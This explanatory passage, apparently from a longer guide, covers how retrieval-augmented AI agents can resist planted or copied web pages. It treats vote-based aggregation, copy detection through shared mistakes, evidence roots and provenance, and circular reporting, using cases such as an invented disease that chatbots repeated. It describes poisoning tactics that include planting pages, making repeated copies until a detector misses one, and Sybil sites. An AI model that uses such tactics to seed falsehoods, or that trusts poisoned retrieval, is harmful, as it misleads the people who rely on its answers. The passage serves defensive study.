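When a model reads ten pages together, a single malicious page can affect the whole answer. RobustRAG, a defence described in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), avoids this by dividing the pages into groups, having a model answer from each group separately, and combining the answers.

Suppose B finds ten pages about the supplier and gets one answer from each. Seven answers are "solvent", one is "bankrupt" and two are "unknown". An attacker who replaces a page can change only that page's answer. Changing two "solvent" answers to "bankrupt" leaves "solvent" ahead by five to three, but changing three produces a tie. The correct answer is therefore certain to win even with two planted pages, whatever they contain.

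Counting answers is harder when they are free text. "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha" name the same mountain, but a simple count would treat them as different answers. RobustRAG includes two methods for combining such answers. A later system, *PRA-RAG* (2026), combines numerical representations of small groups of texts instead.

The guarantee applies only while planted pages are a small enough minority. PRA-RAG's default test has at most one planted text among eight. In Liu, Hong and colleagues' test, the planted posts were the only pages about the invented topics, so a vote would have confirmed the falsehood. Copying can also give a false claim a majority on familiar topics. If B finds ten pages, and one is a false story planted by an attacker and five are reprints of it by honest news sites, six of the ten are wrong. B therefore needs to identify copies before counting votes.

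### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava published a method for detecting copying between websites in 2009. It works because two sites that share a mistake are much more likely to have copied than two that share a correct answer.

Suppose two sites list the years companies were founded. Each site is right 90% of the time when it does its own research, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of ten wrong years. The table compares the case where both sites do their own research with the case where the second copies everything from the first.

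| What the sites share | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies | Evidence for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct year | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |
| The same wrong year | 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.1% | 10% | 100 to 1 |

One shared mistake is about as strong evidence of copying as 44 shared correct years. Independent sites often agree on the correct year because they describe the same facts, but nothing similar would lead them to the same wrong year. The evidence is weaker for a popular misconception, and if every site that is wrong gives the same wrong year, a shared mistake favours copying by only 10 to 1. Sites written with the same language model may also share mistakes without copying each other, though they are not independent either.

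This method requires B to know which answers are mistakes, which is what it is trying to find out. Dong and colleagues' program starts by estimating which answers are true. It uses those estimates to look for copying, gives suspected copiers less weight, and estimates the true answers again, repeating these steps until the results settle. This works best when sites have many facts in common. With three short pages about one bankruptcy, B could still look for shared mistakes in other details, such as the same misspelled name.

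Software can also compare the wording of pages. Metales and colleagues' text detector found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. A second detector checks whether a later article adds any new names, dates or figures. It caught 91% of rewrites by the language model phi4, and 74% when phi4 also invented details. It wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports of the same event. But it caught only 17% of articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add their own details.

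Detecting copies is most useful when B then shows a model only one report from each group. In a test with false claims inserted into real articles, this reduced the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from about 60% to 9% for copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. Detection helps much less if B accepts any claim with two apparently separate sources, because an attacker can keep making copies until the detector misses one. With ten copies and a detector that catches each one 92% of the time, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

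Counting each group once can also discard useful evidence. If two reporters interview the same witness, the second may correct something the first misheard. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) points out that two such reports are worth more than one source but less than two. It gives a formula for the effective number of sources, the same one used earlier for models with correlated errors.

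### Tracing a claim to its origin

Another approach is to ask where each page got its information. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls this the page's "evidence root". Its test counts a claim as corroborated only if the cited pages have at least two different roots, such as separate interviews or measurements. If B's three pages all rely on one blog post, they share one root, so the claim they support does not count as corroborated.

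A page's text doesn't always show where its information came from. Three articles may quote the same statement because each reporter phoned the supplier, or because two of them copied the first. The text could be identical in both cases, and Liu, Zhou and Wang prove that no method can then reliably distinguish the two cases from the text alone. B therefore needs a provenance record to know how many independent sources it has.

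A signature on a web page shows which site published it but not where the site got the claim, so signing every page would not be enough. One person may also have set up a hundred new sites with signed pages, which is a Sybil attack, and those pages should count as one source.

Claims about a page's origin also need corroboration, because they may be false. A planted page can include an invented interview. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that claims about a message's source changed how much weight models gave the message, even when the claims were unverified. To confirm that the interview took place, B would have to ask the person named or find a recording from another source.

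*Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that records the chain of sources behind each claim and ignores corroboration when two chains share an origin or a model family. The system correctly ignored corroboration in eight test cases. Those tests checked how it used its records, but not whether it could discover a hidden connection between sources.

B can check some claims against an authoritative source. Suppose a court register lists 99% of bankrupt companies and wrongly lists one in 10,000 solvent ones. Finding a company in the register would raise the probability that it is bankrupt from 1% to 99%, which is more than three independent web pages would raise it.

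### Circular reporting

In circular reporting, a claim spreads from its source to other publications, which then appear to confirm it. If A publishes its claim about the supplier and a news site repeats it, B may find the news article and take it as independent support for the claim.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye disease called bixonimania and described it in blog posts and two fake preprints (papers published before peer review). She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she used several sources to make the disease seem credible to AI systems. Chatbots began to mention it as a real condition, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Peer-reviewed papers later cited the fake preprints, Reuther (2026) notes in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*. An agent checking a chatbot's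 claim about the disease could then have found a journal article that seemed to support the claim.

Correcting a false claim can add to its repetition. After Germain's hot-dog article, a Business Insider reporter published a rival claim, but a chatbot still named Germain as the champion. Germain suspects this was partly because a BBC article and several blogs had repeated the original claim, although the BBC article explained that it was false.

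In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this process in groups of agents with a simulated web. Some agents promoted false claims in messages and articles. Whenever an honest agent accepted a claim, it published a supporting article that other agents could find in later searches. Up to 96% of honest agents accepted the claims, and acceptance barely fell after the dishonest agents stopped. Corrections aimed at the specific claims worked better than general warnings, but none of the measures eliminated the false beliefs.

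Acceptance remained high even when honest agents published nothing, so circular reporting was not the only cause. The original false articles stayed on the simulated web, and the agents kept their own memories of the claims. On the real web, deleting planted pages may not help immediately. Four days after Liu, Hong and colleagues deleted their posts about the invented concept, Doubao was still citing them.
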